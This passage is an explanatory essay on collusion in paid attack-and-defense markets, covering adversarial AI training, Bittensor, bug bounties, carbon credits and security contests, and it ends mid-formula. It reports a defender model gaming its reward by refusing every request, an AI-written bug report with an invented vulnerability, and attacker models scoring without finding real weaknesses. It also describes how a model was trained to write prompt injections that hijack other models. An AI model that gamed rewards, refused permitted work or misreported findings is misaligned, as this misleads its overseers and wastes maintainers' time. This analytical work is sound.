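# Collusion between paid attackers and defenders in adversarial training markets

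## How one payer can fund both attack and defense, and when staging pays

Adversarial training improves a system by attacking it deliberately and then fixing the weaknesses the attacks expose. The system may be a fraud filter, a program or a large language model, and the attacks may come from hired testers, anonymous accounts or a second model. In an adversarial training market, a payer buys both successful attacks and the defenses that stop them, often from the same budget. The attacker and defender collude when they arrange the contest between themselves and keep both payments.

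Suppose a company offers $1,000 for any invoice that gets past its fraud filter and $500 for a patch that blocks it. One person opens two accounts. The first account submits a fake invoice with an odd character in the supplier's name, which the filter happens to let through. An hour later, the second account submits a rule that blocks the character. The company checks both and finds nothing wrong, since the invoice did get through and the rule does stop it. It pays the person $1,500 in total, and its filter now blocks a trick that no real fraudster was using.

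The invoice is a staged attack because its author made it for a known partner to answer and had no interest in revealing a real weakness. The rule is a matching patch because its author knew of the attack beforehand. The $1,500 is the joint payoff, the total that attacker and defender receive. Colluders compare the joint payoff, less their costs and risks, with what they could have earned honestly.

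### Attackers, defenders and certifiers

Attackers earn money by finding or producing inputs, bugs or fakes that defeat a defense, and defenders earn it by resisting, detecting or patching them. Before either is paid, a certifier decides whether the attack or patch is valid. The certifier can be the payer, a hired referee, a group of voting participants or a computer program.

AI companies now run all of this in-house. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file to hijack a language model that reads it. In each round, the training program draws a task, picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and gives the attacking model a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. The attacker tests drafts on the defending model and submits one.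 Automated checks decide whether the attack followed the rules. The attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and works, and zero if the attack is invalid. The defender earns its own reward by ignoring the attack and finishing the user's original task. These rewards are numbers used in training, not money, but one firm sets them for both sides.

The checks exist because an attacker can score without finding anything. It might edit parts of the defender's record that no outsider could reach. In a related exercise on harmful requests, it might paste in forbidden material and ask only for a translation. OpenAI's filters reject that too. A staged attack is harder to screen out. The fake invoice followed every rule of the format, and the filter actually failed on it.

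Generative adversarial networks (GANs) consist of two neural networks trained against each other. In the design that *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced, a generator turns random noise into fake samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. Training is a minimax game in which the generator is trained to lower the same quantity that the discriminator is trained to raise.

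Bittensor is a blockchain that pays strangers for computing work. It is divided into subnets, separate markets that each have their own task and scoring rule. According to Bittensor's *The network*, miners do the work, validators score it, and the chain pays both in newly issued tokens called emissions. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the default split of a subnet's own token as 18% to the subnet's owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and the people who stake tokens behind them. The chain also issues 0.5 TAO, its main token, every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day across all subnets. Participants act through cryptographic keys. The chain discards any score that a validator gives to its own key (subnet owners are exempt), but this rule does not cover a second key controlled by the same participant.

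### Four behaviors that go by the name of collusion

The invoice was a case of staging by one owner. Such staging relies on Sybil identities, which are accounts that one owner runs and presents as independent participants. A solver on Truebit, a market for outsourced computation, could do the same by challenging its own wrong answer from a second account. Extra accounts are easy to create. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) treats public-key identities as free to generate in any number. A lone owner also doesn't have to pay a partner, trust one, or worry that one will inform.

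A coalition, by contrast, consists of separate people who share information or money against the rules. They have to agree on a split, and any of them can cheat the others or confess. *Prrr* (2025), which proposes a reward scheme for reporting on blockchains, argues that if no group can raise its total by colluding, no single owner can gain from fake accounts (Sybil identities). If one could, several real participants could earn more by cooperating in the same way. A scheme that stops fake accounts does not necessarily stop coalitions, however. The argument also fails when coalitions break down only because the partners distrust each other, since distrust does not stop one person with two accounts.

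Evaluators can free-ride on other people's work without faking an attack. A Bittensor validator can copy the scores that others have submitted, skip the testing and still get paid, because the formula in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives more emissions to validators who stay close to the consensus. The payer loses an independent check, and an investigator looking for planted attacks would find none.

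Trained systems can also stop competing without anyone intending it. In this degenerate outcome, training settles or cycles, and the opponents score well or stop changing without becoming more capable. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained two language models against each other. A judge gave each attack a score *A* between 0 and 1. The attacker earned *A* and the defender 1 − *A*, so a model could only lose points on that score by helping its opponent. The attacks still grew more alike, and two recent remedies failed to prevent it. Wallace and colleagues saw something similar in early runs with a single defender, where the attacker often narrowed to a small class of strategies. Training against many defenders at once gave it an incentive to find each one's particular weakness.

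Defenders can also take a shortcut. A model rewarded only with 1 − *A* can score very well by refusing every request, so Bullwinkel and colleagues added harmless requests and rewarded helpful answers to them. The remedy in all of these cases was to change the training. Fines and identity checks would not have helped, because there was no owner to fine or hidden partner to identify.

### The payoff condition

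For staging by an owner or a coalition, the decision comes down to one inequality. Let *a* be the payment for the attack and *d* the payment for the defense. Staging costs *c*, the payer detects it with probability *q*, and detection costs the colluders both payments plus a further loss *L*. Honest work in the same time would have earned *h*. Staging pays when

$$(1-q)(a+d) - c - qL > h$$

or, solving for the detection probability, when

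$$q < \frac{a+d-c-h}{a+d+L}.$$

Solving the same inequality for *L* gives the smallest penalty that deters at a given *q*. For a coalition, *h* must include the honest earnings of all its members. If the inequality holds, some split of the money leaves each member better off.

Suppose *a* = 1,000 and *d* = 500 as before, with *c* = 50, *L* = 2,000 and *h* = 300. These figures are made up for illustration. The threshold detection rate is 1,150 / 3,500, or about 0.33. At a detection rate of 20%, staging brings in 750 on average, well above the 300 from honest work. At 40%, it brings in only 50 on average, which is still a profit, but a sensible owner would do the honest work instead.

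Everything so far assumes that the payer funds both sides. Suppose instead that defenders post a deposit, and a successful attacker's 1,000 comes out of it. An independent attacker still gains 1,000 from the defender, but someone who owns both accounts only moves the money from one to the other, so the joint payoff falls to the 500 for the patch. Staging then pays only while *q* is below 0.06.

Burning part of a payment, by destroying or withholding it so that no participant receives it, also shrinks the joint payoff. If the payer still funds the attack but burns half of the 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.22. Burning has more effect when combined with a deposit, because the colluders are then destroying their own money. In this example, a 15% burn is enough to make staging no better than honest work, even if nobody ever detects it.

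| Source of the attack payment | Joint payoff if undetected | Staging pays while *q* is below |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payer | 1,500 | 0.33 |
| Payer, half burned | 1,000 | 0.22 |
| Defender's deposit | 500 | 0.06 |
| Defender's deposit, 15% burned | 350 | never pays |

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of these rules because it holds everything else fixed. Burning half of the attack payment also takes money from honest attackers. If their earnings fell to 150 as a result, the threshold would rise back to 0.27. Honest defenders who could lose a deposit will also want better pay, and a defense payment of 1,000 instead of 500 would put the deposit rule's threshold at 0.22. In the extreme case, zero-sum scoring, one role loses every point the other gains. The joint payoff is then zero and staging only costs money, but the average honest participant also earns nothing, so the payer has to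 attract people in some other way.

Unlike a burned payment, a burned entry fee adds nothing to *L*, because it is gone before the cheating starts. Bittensor acknowledges that once a miner has registered, it has nothing left at stake. Bittensor's *The V437 Upgrade* (2026) therefore introduced a bond. A subnet can lock a share *p* of the registration price *T* instead of burning it, and the chain releases *k* tokens of the bond for every token the miner earns. If validators stop scoring a miner, its earnings stop and the rest of the bond stays frozen. A cheater who earns *E* before this happens ends up with *E* + min(*kE*, *pT*) − *T*.

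Bittensor illustrates the bond with a miner who games a trading subnet, but the example supports the bond less well than the text suggests. The price is 10 tokens, with 90% of it locked and *k* = 0.2, so the cheater breaks even after earning about 8.3. If the chain had burned all 10 tokens, the cheater would have had to earn 10 to break even. At the same price, the bond is a weaker deterrent than a full burn because some of it always comes back. The cheater earns about 80 before the ban and, by Bittensor's formula, would have recovered the entire bond after earning 45.

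A bond allows a higher price, since honest miners get most of it back. In a second illustration from the same release, the burned part stays at 100, the full price rises to about 600, and the cheater's break-even point moves from 100 to 400. The bond is live on Bittensor's main network but off by default in every subnet, according to *Miner collateral*, a guide from the network-tracking site Taostats.

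### Repetition, reputation and a bribed certifier

The inequality covers a single exchange. An owner who expects to keep working has more to lose, because a ban also ends future honest earnings. With nine more rounds of honest work ahead at 300 each, the ban adds 2,700 to *L* and the threshold falls from 0.33 to about 0.19. A good reputation has the same effect if it brings better-paid work. Both effects disappear when the owner can return under a new name at no cost, so cheap identities are a problem even for a payer who is good at catching cheats. Repetition can also raise *q*, since a pair of accounts that keeps answering each other leaves a pattern, but in a coalition of separate people it builds the trust that holds them together.

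A certifier who joins the coalition does more damage. If nobody else checks, *q* drops to zero and the size of *L* no longer matters. In the worked example, staging then yields 1,450 against 300 from honest work, which leaves up to 1,150 for a bribe. If the attack payment comes out of the defender's deposit, the colluders can offer at most 150, so the funding rule still limits the bribe even when detection has failed completely.

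*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between a certifier who takes such a bribe to look and then misreport the result, and one who takes it in advance and doesn't look at all.

### The economics of supervisors and the people they supervise

Economists worked on the general problem well before these markets existed. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), Tirole studied a three-level organization in which a principal pays, an agent does the work, and a supervisor can observe more of that work than the principal can. In an adversarial training market, the certifier is the supervisor, and attackers and defenders are the agents.

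Tirole's main example is a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer who inspects a sample. The principal sees only that parts arrive. If every payment is visible, the principal can pay the engineer a flat wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do best by agreeing on whichever report brings in the most money and dividing the gain. The report then carries no information, and the principal gains nothing by hiring the engineer. Tirole presents this as an extreme case. If the principal can later observe something that depends on the true quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it too, and inspection regains some value. For a payer who buys attacks and patches, that later observation would be how the defense fares against attackers from outside the market.

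The secret reward is usually a favor rather than cash, which would be too easy to prove. Tirole's examples include defense contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with, and workers who don't strike against a lenient foreman. Long relationships make such favors easier to enforce. This helps explain why organizations rotate managers and bring in outside consultants, even when this means losing people who know the work.

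Another response is to have supervisors divide a fixed pot, so that a generous report for one agent leaves less for the others. Bittensor's emissions work roughly this way, since a validator's scores change the miners' shares but not the total. Tirole also saw that a supervisor can still favor some agents in return for a cut.

Later work examined what keeps colluders from striking a perfect bargain. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) models partners who hide things from each other as well as from the principal. Each may lie to the other to get a better share, and the principal can exploit this. How much it helps depends on what the partners know. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998), two people report how much they value a public good. If their valuations are unrelated and the contract may treat the two differently,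 the principal can prevent collusion without loss. If the valuations are correlated, the principal generally has to accept an inefficient amount of the good to prevent collusion.

*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) applies this idea to the supervisor. In its model, a supervisor is most useful when they know something about the agent but not everything, and useless when they know nothing or everything. A supervisor who knows everything can bargain with the agent without friction, because neither has secrets from the other. The two in effect become one party, and the principal learns nothing extra from having a supervisor. One person with two accounts is already in this position, so a payer gains nothing from rules that rely on the accounts hiding things from each other.

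## Bug bounties: planted, stolen and invented vulnerabilities

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. A company can run the program itself or pay a platform such as HackerOne to host it and often to handle reports and payments too (Ellis and Bollampalli, *Bug Bounties and FOSS*). Participants, called hunters, earn nothing for a search that finds no valid flaw. The company buys the attack from hunters as a report, and its own salaried developers usually write the patch. Some programs have also paid outsiders for patches.

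### From report to payment

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. His *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how reports moved through the bounty program that curl then ran. Hunters submitted reports privately on HackerOne. A team of seven maintainers replied within an hour on average, then checked whether the flaw was real, which took hours to days. They dismissed most reports at this stage. When a report held up, the team and the hunter agreed on its severity and worked out a first patch together.

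Bug bounty programs pay at different stages. The software company GitLab may pay part of an award at triage, when reports are first sorted, according to its *HackerOne Process*. The approval required depends on the flaw's severity, and after 30 days GitLab may pay an approved award before anyone has confirmed the fix. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for open-source software supported by company donations, pays later. HackerOne, which hosts it, requires the project's maintainers to accept, fix and publish the flaw before the hunter can claim payment. The hunter gets 80% of the payment and the project gets 20%, according to HackerOne's *Rise of Internet Bug Bounty*.

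| Step | Who could cheat | How |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | A developer | Plants a flaw for an outside partner to report |
| Reporting | A hunter | Invents a flaw or exaggerates a real one |
| Triage | Platform or company staff | Copy another hunter's report, or approve a bad one for a cut |
| Fixing | A developer or paid fixer | Supplies a matching patch |
| Payment | An owner of several accounts | Collects under more than one name |

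Maintainers who try to reproduce an invented flaw will normally fail, though the attempt takes time. Reproducing a flaw does not protect them against planted flaws or stolen reports, because in both cases the flaw is real.

### Planted bugs

A developer deliberately leaves a length check out of a new feature. After the release, a friend reports the flaw, collects the bounty and gives the developer half. The developer then writes the patch during working hours. In the terms used earlier, the report is a staged attack and the fix is a matching patch, although here the defender earns an ordinary salary.

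There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of this in a bug bounty. In the nearest proven case, David Tinley, a contractor who built spreadsheets for Siemens, hid code in them that made them malfunction after a certain date. Siemens, unaware of the cause, called him back to repair them. He pleaded guilty in 2019. Intent was fairly easy to show once someone found the code, since code that breaks a spreadsheet on a chosen date has no innocent purpose. It would be harder to show that someone left out a length check on purpose, because honest programmers often forget them.

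A long delay or a serious flaw does not point to foul play either. Log4j, a logging tool built into much commercial software, acquired a critical flaw in 2013 through what Ellis and Bollampalli call an otherwise unremarkable update. Nobody reported it until November 2021. A project's version history would show who added such a line and when, but not why. To prove that a developer planted a flaw, investigators would need evidence from outside the code, such as messages or a payment between the developer and the bounty hunter.

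They could also look for a hunter who keeps finding flaws in one developer's work soon after its release. But some honest hunters specialize in one component and would produce the same pattern, and a pair who colluded only once would leave no pattern. One-time hunters are common. In the public records of the Internet Bug Bounty, Ellis and Bollampalli counted 340 hunters with a successful report, of whom 208, or 61%, had only one. These hunters also lose little from a ban, which keeps the penalty in the payoff condition low.

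The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that planting is rare. A better reason to expect little of it, at least among salaried developers, is that the scheme pays little relative to its risk. The developer could lose their job. The flaw has to get past code review and automated tests, and then the partner has to report it before anyone else does, since programs generally pay only for the first valid report. Being first has become harder now that many outsiders can scan the same code with AI. However, an unpaid maintainer has no salary to lose, and a few companies offer bounties large enough that the scheme might be worth the risk.

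A developer can also cheat without planting a flaw, by telling a friend about a real one instead of fixing it. The friend reports it, and the company pays a bounty for knowledge it had already bought with the developer's salary. The code doesn't look suspicious because the mistake was genuine. The company still gets some benefit, because the patch removes a weakness that a real attacker could have found.

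### The HackerOne insider case

It is easier to prove that someone stole a report than that someone planted a bug, because the original report exists and is dated. Even so, Risky Biz News noted that rumors of theft had circulated for years without proof before HackerOne disclosed a case on July 1, 2022.

The thief was an employee who had access to customers' vulnerability reports from April 4 to June 23 of that year. Using the name "rzlr", the employee contacted customers outside the platform and reported flaws that hunters had already submitted through it, hoping to collect further bounties. According to HackerOne's incident report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*, the scheme was discovered after a customer asked the company on June 22 to investigate a report sent from outside the platform. The report resembled an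 earlier one, and its sender had used intimidating language. Hunters often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this was a coincidence.

HackerOne's logs of who had opened which report pointed to a single employee, as Security Affairs reported. The investigators also found a sockpuppet, a second account under a false identity, that had already received bounties. According to Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022), the payment trail led from this account to the employee.

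According to the timeline in The Stack, HackerOne identified a likely culprit within 11 hours of the customer's call. On June 23 it cut off the employee's access and locked the laptop remotely. It interviewed the employee on June 24, took possession of the laptop on June 27, and by June 29 had notified seven customers it knew or suspected the employee had contacted. It fired the employee on June 30. Meanwhile, a Twitter account in the name of rzlr had accused HackerOne of making baseless claims.

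Weeks earlier, on May 9, rzlr had contacted the software company Sage directly. Sage answered that it would consider a bounty only for a report made through HackerOne. Rzlr then filed one there, but it duplicated another researcher's older report, and Sage paid nothing. A central record of earlier reports therefore helps protect only customers who refuse to pay for reports made outside it.

One person could commit this fraud alone, using a hunter's account and access to other hunters' reports. Customers risked paying twice for one flaw. HackerOne's founder and technology chief, Alex Rice, rejected the suggestion that too many employees could see the database, and said that this access was central to the person's daily work. The company promised more staff to watch for insider threats, software to flag unusual access to reports, and further simulated attacks by insiders. These measures make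 detection more likely but do not remove the temptation to commit such fraud.

An employee who passed the reports to a friend would have been harder to catch. The access log would still exist, but the payments would lead to someone with no visible link to the company. The customer's original clue, a duplicate report, is also weaker evidence than it used to be. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) treats duplicates as a routine result of several people running the same AI tools. A thief accused of copying a report can now say that one of these tools found the flaw.

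### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

The same slides from October 2026 debunk a report that an AI system invented for curl. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the debugging session was made up and the crash never happened. Hunters were already sending worthless reports before language models. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, told Ellis and Bollampalli about "beg bounty" hunters, who send many poor reports in the hope that somebody pays. Language models let them produce long, confident-sounding reports with almost no effort.

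curl had started its bounty in April 2019. Over the life of the program it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and hunters received more than $100,000, according to daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), in which Stenberg announced the closure. That averages about $1,150 per vulnerability. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but from the start of 2025 the rate fell below 5%. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026. Not every false report was a fraud, since Stenberg presumed that AI had misled some of the people who sent them.

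Stenberg considered charging hunters a small fee for each report, so that submitting invented vulnerabilities would cost them money. But a fee would have kept out some people with real findings, and removing the reward was simpler than handling international payments and refunds.

Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. The same announcement gave figures from HackerOne, which had compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Curl's report volume had risen sharply, while theirs had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Bounties alone can't explain that difference, and Stenberg left the question open.

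A simple story about incentives also does not easily explain the months that followed. curl had left HackerOne when it dropped the bounty but returned to it for reporting about a month later, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Reports again arrived in large numbers, and most now described something real. By October, AI-assisted reports were typically accurate, though much too wordy, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026, records about 10 new reports per day during one stretch that month, compared with three or four per week a year earlier.

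From October 26, curl made all reports of low or medium severity public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg estimated that over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). The project also joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic's analysis rated one of them medium and the other 44 low (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). By mid-November the maintainers had confirmed five and considered almost all of the rest to be ordinary bugs (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, November 14, 2026). They had 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be published with the next release.

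Reports kept flooding in after curl stopped paying bounties, but invented ones largely disappeared. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI models improved over the same months, and curl's figures cannot separate the two causes. The maintainers' work has changed more than it has shrunk. An invented report wastes an afternoon, but an accurate report of a harmless bug can take longer because somebody has to work out whether an attacker could use it.

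### Paying both the finder and the fixer

A program that pays outsiders for both reports and patches comes closest to the invoice example, in which one person with two accounts was paid for both. The platform huntr, launched in early 2020, was built to pay for both. *How a startup wants to help secure the open source ecosystem*, by its founders Nygate, Mimoni and Slome, gives the reward for a fix as $25, payable once huntr had approved it. The best hunters could become "sheriffs" and earn money by reviewing other people's fixes, so some of the people certifying fixes came from the same pool as those writing them.

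In its early public repository, huntr recorded a discloser and a fixer for each vulnerability. The instructions had no rule against one person being both. Once a report passed automatic quality checks, the system published it without human approval. Fixers worked on huntr's copy of the package to avoid bothering its maintainers, but this also excluded the people best placed to notice something odd. Few people would have taken the trouble to stage a flaw with $25 at stake.

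By April 2024, huntr's rules had become more careful and gave maintainers a larger role. Its *Terms of Service* offered a bounty for a valid report and usually another 25% for a valid fix. The project's maintainer normally decided whether each was valid. Maintainers could report flaws in their own projects but received no bounty for them. They could be paid for fixing flaws that others had reported.

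These terms prevent a maintainer from planting a flaw and openly claiming the bounty for it, but a partner could still claim it. On a $1,000 bounty, the partner would collect $1,000 for the report and the maintainer $250 for the fix, and the maintainer would have certified both. A second account would work equally well if huntr failed to connect it to the maintainer. Bittensor's rule against validators scoring their own key has the same gap. The fix bonus is only a fifth of the joint payoff here, so abolishing it would barely reduce the temptation.

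The terms also allowed huntr to check reports itself, withhold payment if it reasonably suspected fraud, try to recover money already paid and close the accounts involved. They required contributors to provide payment details, the kind of record that exposed the HackerOne employee. Later terms also allowed huntr's own team to validate reports and fixes. This is the most important of these safeguards against collusion, because a dishonest maintainer no longer has to be the only one certifying them.

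There seems to be no documented case of planted bugs, or of a finder and fixer colluding, on huntr. The best survey evidence comes from *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024), which surveyed 51 maintainers who had used huntr about the difficulties of reviewing reports and sorted their answers into 12 challenges. Low-quality or spam reports came up most often, from 22 maintainers. Nine mentioned exaggerated severity, and one interviewee described hunters who selected the maximum on every scale to see if it would get through. Collusion is not among the 12 challenges, but the maintainers would have been party to any such scheme and were unlikely to volunteer it.

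Google also pays for patches to open-source software. Its *Patch Rewards Program Rules* require a patch to be at least a month old when submitted, so that Google can see whether the maintainers have kept it, and limit each person to three submissions a month. The waiting period screens out bad patches but does little against a matching patch, which works and which the maintainers therefore have good reason to keep. The monthly cap at least limits what one account can earn from matching patches.

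Huntr stopped accepting reports on open-source software on June 30, 2026, and now runs contests in which people attack AI systems for ranked prizes. It cited the burden on maintainers as a major reason and did not mention collusion. Still, the new format prevents the scheme described above, because Huntr controls the systems under attack and decides which attacks count. A contestant would need inside help to plant a weakness.

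### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Carbon markets offer better measurements of what happens when people are paid to remove a harm they can produce. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. Under the accounting rules of the time, one tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories that destroyed the gas received credits that could sell for far more than it cost to destroy, so a factory could profit by producing more of it.

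Schneider and Kollmuss studied Russian projects of this kind in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015). The HFC-23 came from chemical plants in Perm and Kirovo-Chepetsk, and the study also covered SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. Every project increased its waste gas production to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn extra credits. The study compared each plant with its own past, so a change in equipment or demand might account for part of the increase, but it is hard to believe that such changes coincided with the new incentives at every plant.

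Regulators had already run into this problem in carbon markets. In 2011 the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations program for projects in developing countries, lowered its limit on the HFC-23 that could earn credits from 3% to 1% of a plant's HCFC-22 output. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol required the countries that join it to destroy the gas as far as practicable, which plants had previously been paid to do.

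Bug bounties create the same incentive as the waste gas credits but otherwise have little in common with them. Unlike the Russian plants, a developer who inserts a bug needs a secret partner and has to disguise the bug as somebody else's discovery. The developer also risks dismissal and possibly prosecution. Waste gas is metered and every tonne earns the same credit, whereas a bounty program pays for each flaw only once and somebody has to judge its value. The most important difference is that a regulator can estimate how much HFC-23 a well-run plant should produce and refuse to pay for more, while nobody knows how many security flaws to expect from an honest programmer in a year.

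## Build It, Break It, Fix It: a contest that scores builders against breakers

When a developer plants a flaw that is then reported through a bug bounty, the company pays the reward, not the developer. Build It, Break It, Fix It, a programming contest started at the University of Maryland, instead deducts points for each flaw from the team that wrote the code. Its organizers argued that this leaves builders and breakers no reason to collude. That is true of points, but the contest awarded prize money by rank, which could still give teams a reason to collude.

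### The three phases

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three contests held in 2015 with a total of 116 teams. Each contest had three phases, each lasting about two weeks. In the first phase, teams wrote a program to a published specification, in any language they liked. The spring task was a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system. The fall task, used in two contests, was a cash machine and its bank server. A program went forward only if it passed the correctness tests and the team had not deliberately made the code hard to read.

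In the second phase, teams downloaded each other's source code and looked for bugs. Breakers reported a bug by submitting a test case. For ordinary bugs, the contest software ran the test on the target and on the organizers' reference program, and accepted the report only if the reference passed and the target failed. Security failures had their own automatic tests. In spring, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and the software accepted 9,482 of them.

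In the third phase, builders saw the reports against their programs and could repair the flaws. If one repair resolved several reports, they counted as a single bug and the builder got the extra points back. The organizers had to confirm that each repair fixed only one flaw, which usually took a minute or two. One full-time person and two part-time judges could therefore run the spring contest.

### Scoring

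The contest measured points in units of *M*, which the organizers set to 50. A builder earned *M* for each mandatory correctness test, *M*/2 for each optional one, and up to *M* for each performance test. Every distinct bug then cost the builder *P* points:

- *M*/2 for a correctness bug
- *M* for a crash that violated memory safety, meaning that the program misused the computer's memory
- 2*M* for a security failure, such as leaking a customer's balance

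The breaker who found the bug gained the same *P* points. If *N* teams found it, each received *P*/*N*. So if only one breaker found a security failure, that breaker gained 100 points and the builder lost 100.

The organizers argued that this zero-sum scoring discourages collusion. A builder who reveals a bug to a breaker loses points, and a breaker who keeps quiet about a bug gives up points, so "neither have incentive to assist one another". *Build It Break It*, an earlier workshop paper by Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, made the same argument and called discouraging collusion "crucial" to fair outcomes. A Bittensor scheme discussed below relies on similar reasoning.

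The organizers also considered two breakers who share their bugs, and expected the *P*/*N* split to discourage them. It does when nobody else finds the bug, because the pair earns *P* in total whether one of them reports it or both do. But if a rival also reports the bug, the pair gets *P*/2 when one of them reports it and 2*P*/3 when both do, at the rival's expense. The split therefore favors anyone who controls several entrants, including a single breaker using Sybil identities.

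Two builders could also help each other. The organizers used software and judges to catch shared code, but they had no way to detect teams that privately tested each other's programs before the deadline. They considered this a minor problem because the contest was meant to produce secure code.

### Points and prizes

A team's building score and its breaking score were separate, and each had its own ranking. In fall 2015, the best university builders won $2,400 and $1,500 and the best breakers $2,000 and $1,250, according to UMIACS's *Winning Teams Crowned in Second Annual Build It, Break It, Fix It Contest*. Everyone below second place won nothing. (Teams from an online course on Coursera competed for course credit and had a separate ranking.)

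A builder in fifth place could plant flaws and tell a friend, who is third among the breakers, where they are. The points would still sum to zero, since the friend would gain what the builder lost. But the builder's points had no cash value, while the friend's might be enough for second place and $1,250, so together they could make money. The builder could judge before the deadline whether this was worth doing, because the scoreboard was live. The friend would also have had few competitors, since Ruef and colleagues count six building teams and four breaking teams in the student contest.

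In the fall contest, one builder could give away at most 6.5*M*, or 325 points. The software could not tell whether two privacy breaks exploited the same weakness, so the contest counted at most one privacy break and one integrity break (an unauthorized change to data) against each program. These were worth 2*M* each. Ruef and colleagues report a limit of five correctness reports per target, which adds 5 × *M*/2.

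| Planted flaws | Partner's gain | Points at *M* = 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One privacy, one integrity, five correctness | 6.5*M* | 325 |
| The same, if three other teams find them all | 1.625*M* | 81 |
| One privacy, one integrity, five memory-safety crashes | 9*M* | 450 |
| Five security failures, under the 2016 rules | 10*M* | 500 |

The last row shows the effect of the cap. In 2016 the organizers used a new task, a database with several users, and could trace each security failure to its cause. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the earlier paper, says the organizers therefore dropped the cap on security breaks and allowed five reports of any kind per target. It also gives the fall 2015 limit as ten, which would raise the first row to 9*M*.

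For comparison, in Ruef and colleagues' statistical model of the 2015 breaking scores, each additional team member was associated with about 430 more points. One friendly builder was thus worth somewhat less than one more teammate. Several friendly builders would be worth more, and since teams could form freely and compete remotely, one person might try to enter a few teams under different names. Each entry would still need a working program, which takes real effort to build, but a team that has built one honestly and fallen behind has already made that effort.

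The *P*/*N* split does less than the second row suggests, because the organizers relied on builders' repairs to show which reports described the same bug. If a builder repairs nothing, duplicate correctness reports still count, so the partner could report one planted bug in five different forms and keep the points for all five. Rivals who found the bug would also keep their full points, so the best flaw to plant is one that only the partner can use. In the fall task, a builder could have made the cash machine attach a second copy of each message, encrypted so that only the partner could read it. Other breakers would see this in the source code and could complain to the organizers, but they couldn't submit a working test because they couldn't read the messages.

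All of this follows from the published rules. The organizers do not seem to have recorded any case of a builder and a breaker colluding, but collusion would have been hard to spot in their records, because a colluding builder who skips the repair phase looks like the many honest teams that lost interest. In the fall contest, repairs covered only 966 of the 2,482 accepted reports, and most of the teams with the worst losses fixed nothing. The best evidence would probably be in the saved history of each team's code. If a flaw appeared just before the deadline in a part that had worked, that would at least justify a closer look.

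A breaker with no hope of a prize could also protect a friendly builder by not reporting bugs in the builder's code. This is less useful, because any other breaker can still report them.

### Paying everyone by score

Ruef and colleagues suggested paying all participants in proportion to their final scores, to give trailing builders a reason to repair their programs. The change would also affect collusion. If every point were worth $1 in both categories, the builder who gives away 325 points would lose $325 and the friend would gain $325. If other teams also found some of the flaws and the split applied, the pair would lose money.

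Proportional pay removes the profit from collusion only if each point lost costs the builder as much as the breaker earns for a point gained. If a breaking point pays $2 and a building point $1, the same transfer earns the pair $325. An organizer who sets aside a fixed sum for each category and divides it by score would almost certainly end up with unequal rates, since total scores in the two categories differ. Extra prizes for the top ranks would also make collusion profitable again. So would a floor at zero, because a builder who has reached it can give away more points without losing money.

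In 2016 the organizers tried prizes that rose with the final score, but Parker and colleagues report that participation in the repair phase did not increase. The change was not designed to test collusion, so the result is weak evidence about it, but it suggests that modest payments per point may not matter much to teams that have stopped caring about the contest.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took a different approach in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in open-source software without human help. The contest paid each team for both attack and defense, and no team lost points when another scored.

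DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives 2 points for an input that reliably crashes a program and 6 for a patch that removes the flaw. Both values fell steadily over the time allowed, to half at the deadline. A team that correctly paired its crash with its patch earned another half of their combined value, and a wrong pairing cost it the same amount. A flaw found, patched and paired almost at once was therefore worth close to 12 points. Teams could earn a few more by judging whether reports from the organizers described real flaws and linking those reports to their own work. To discourage guessing, the organizers multiplied each team's score on a program by

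$$1-(1-r)^4$$

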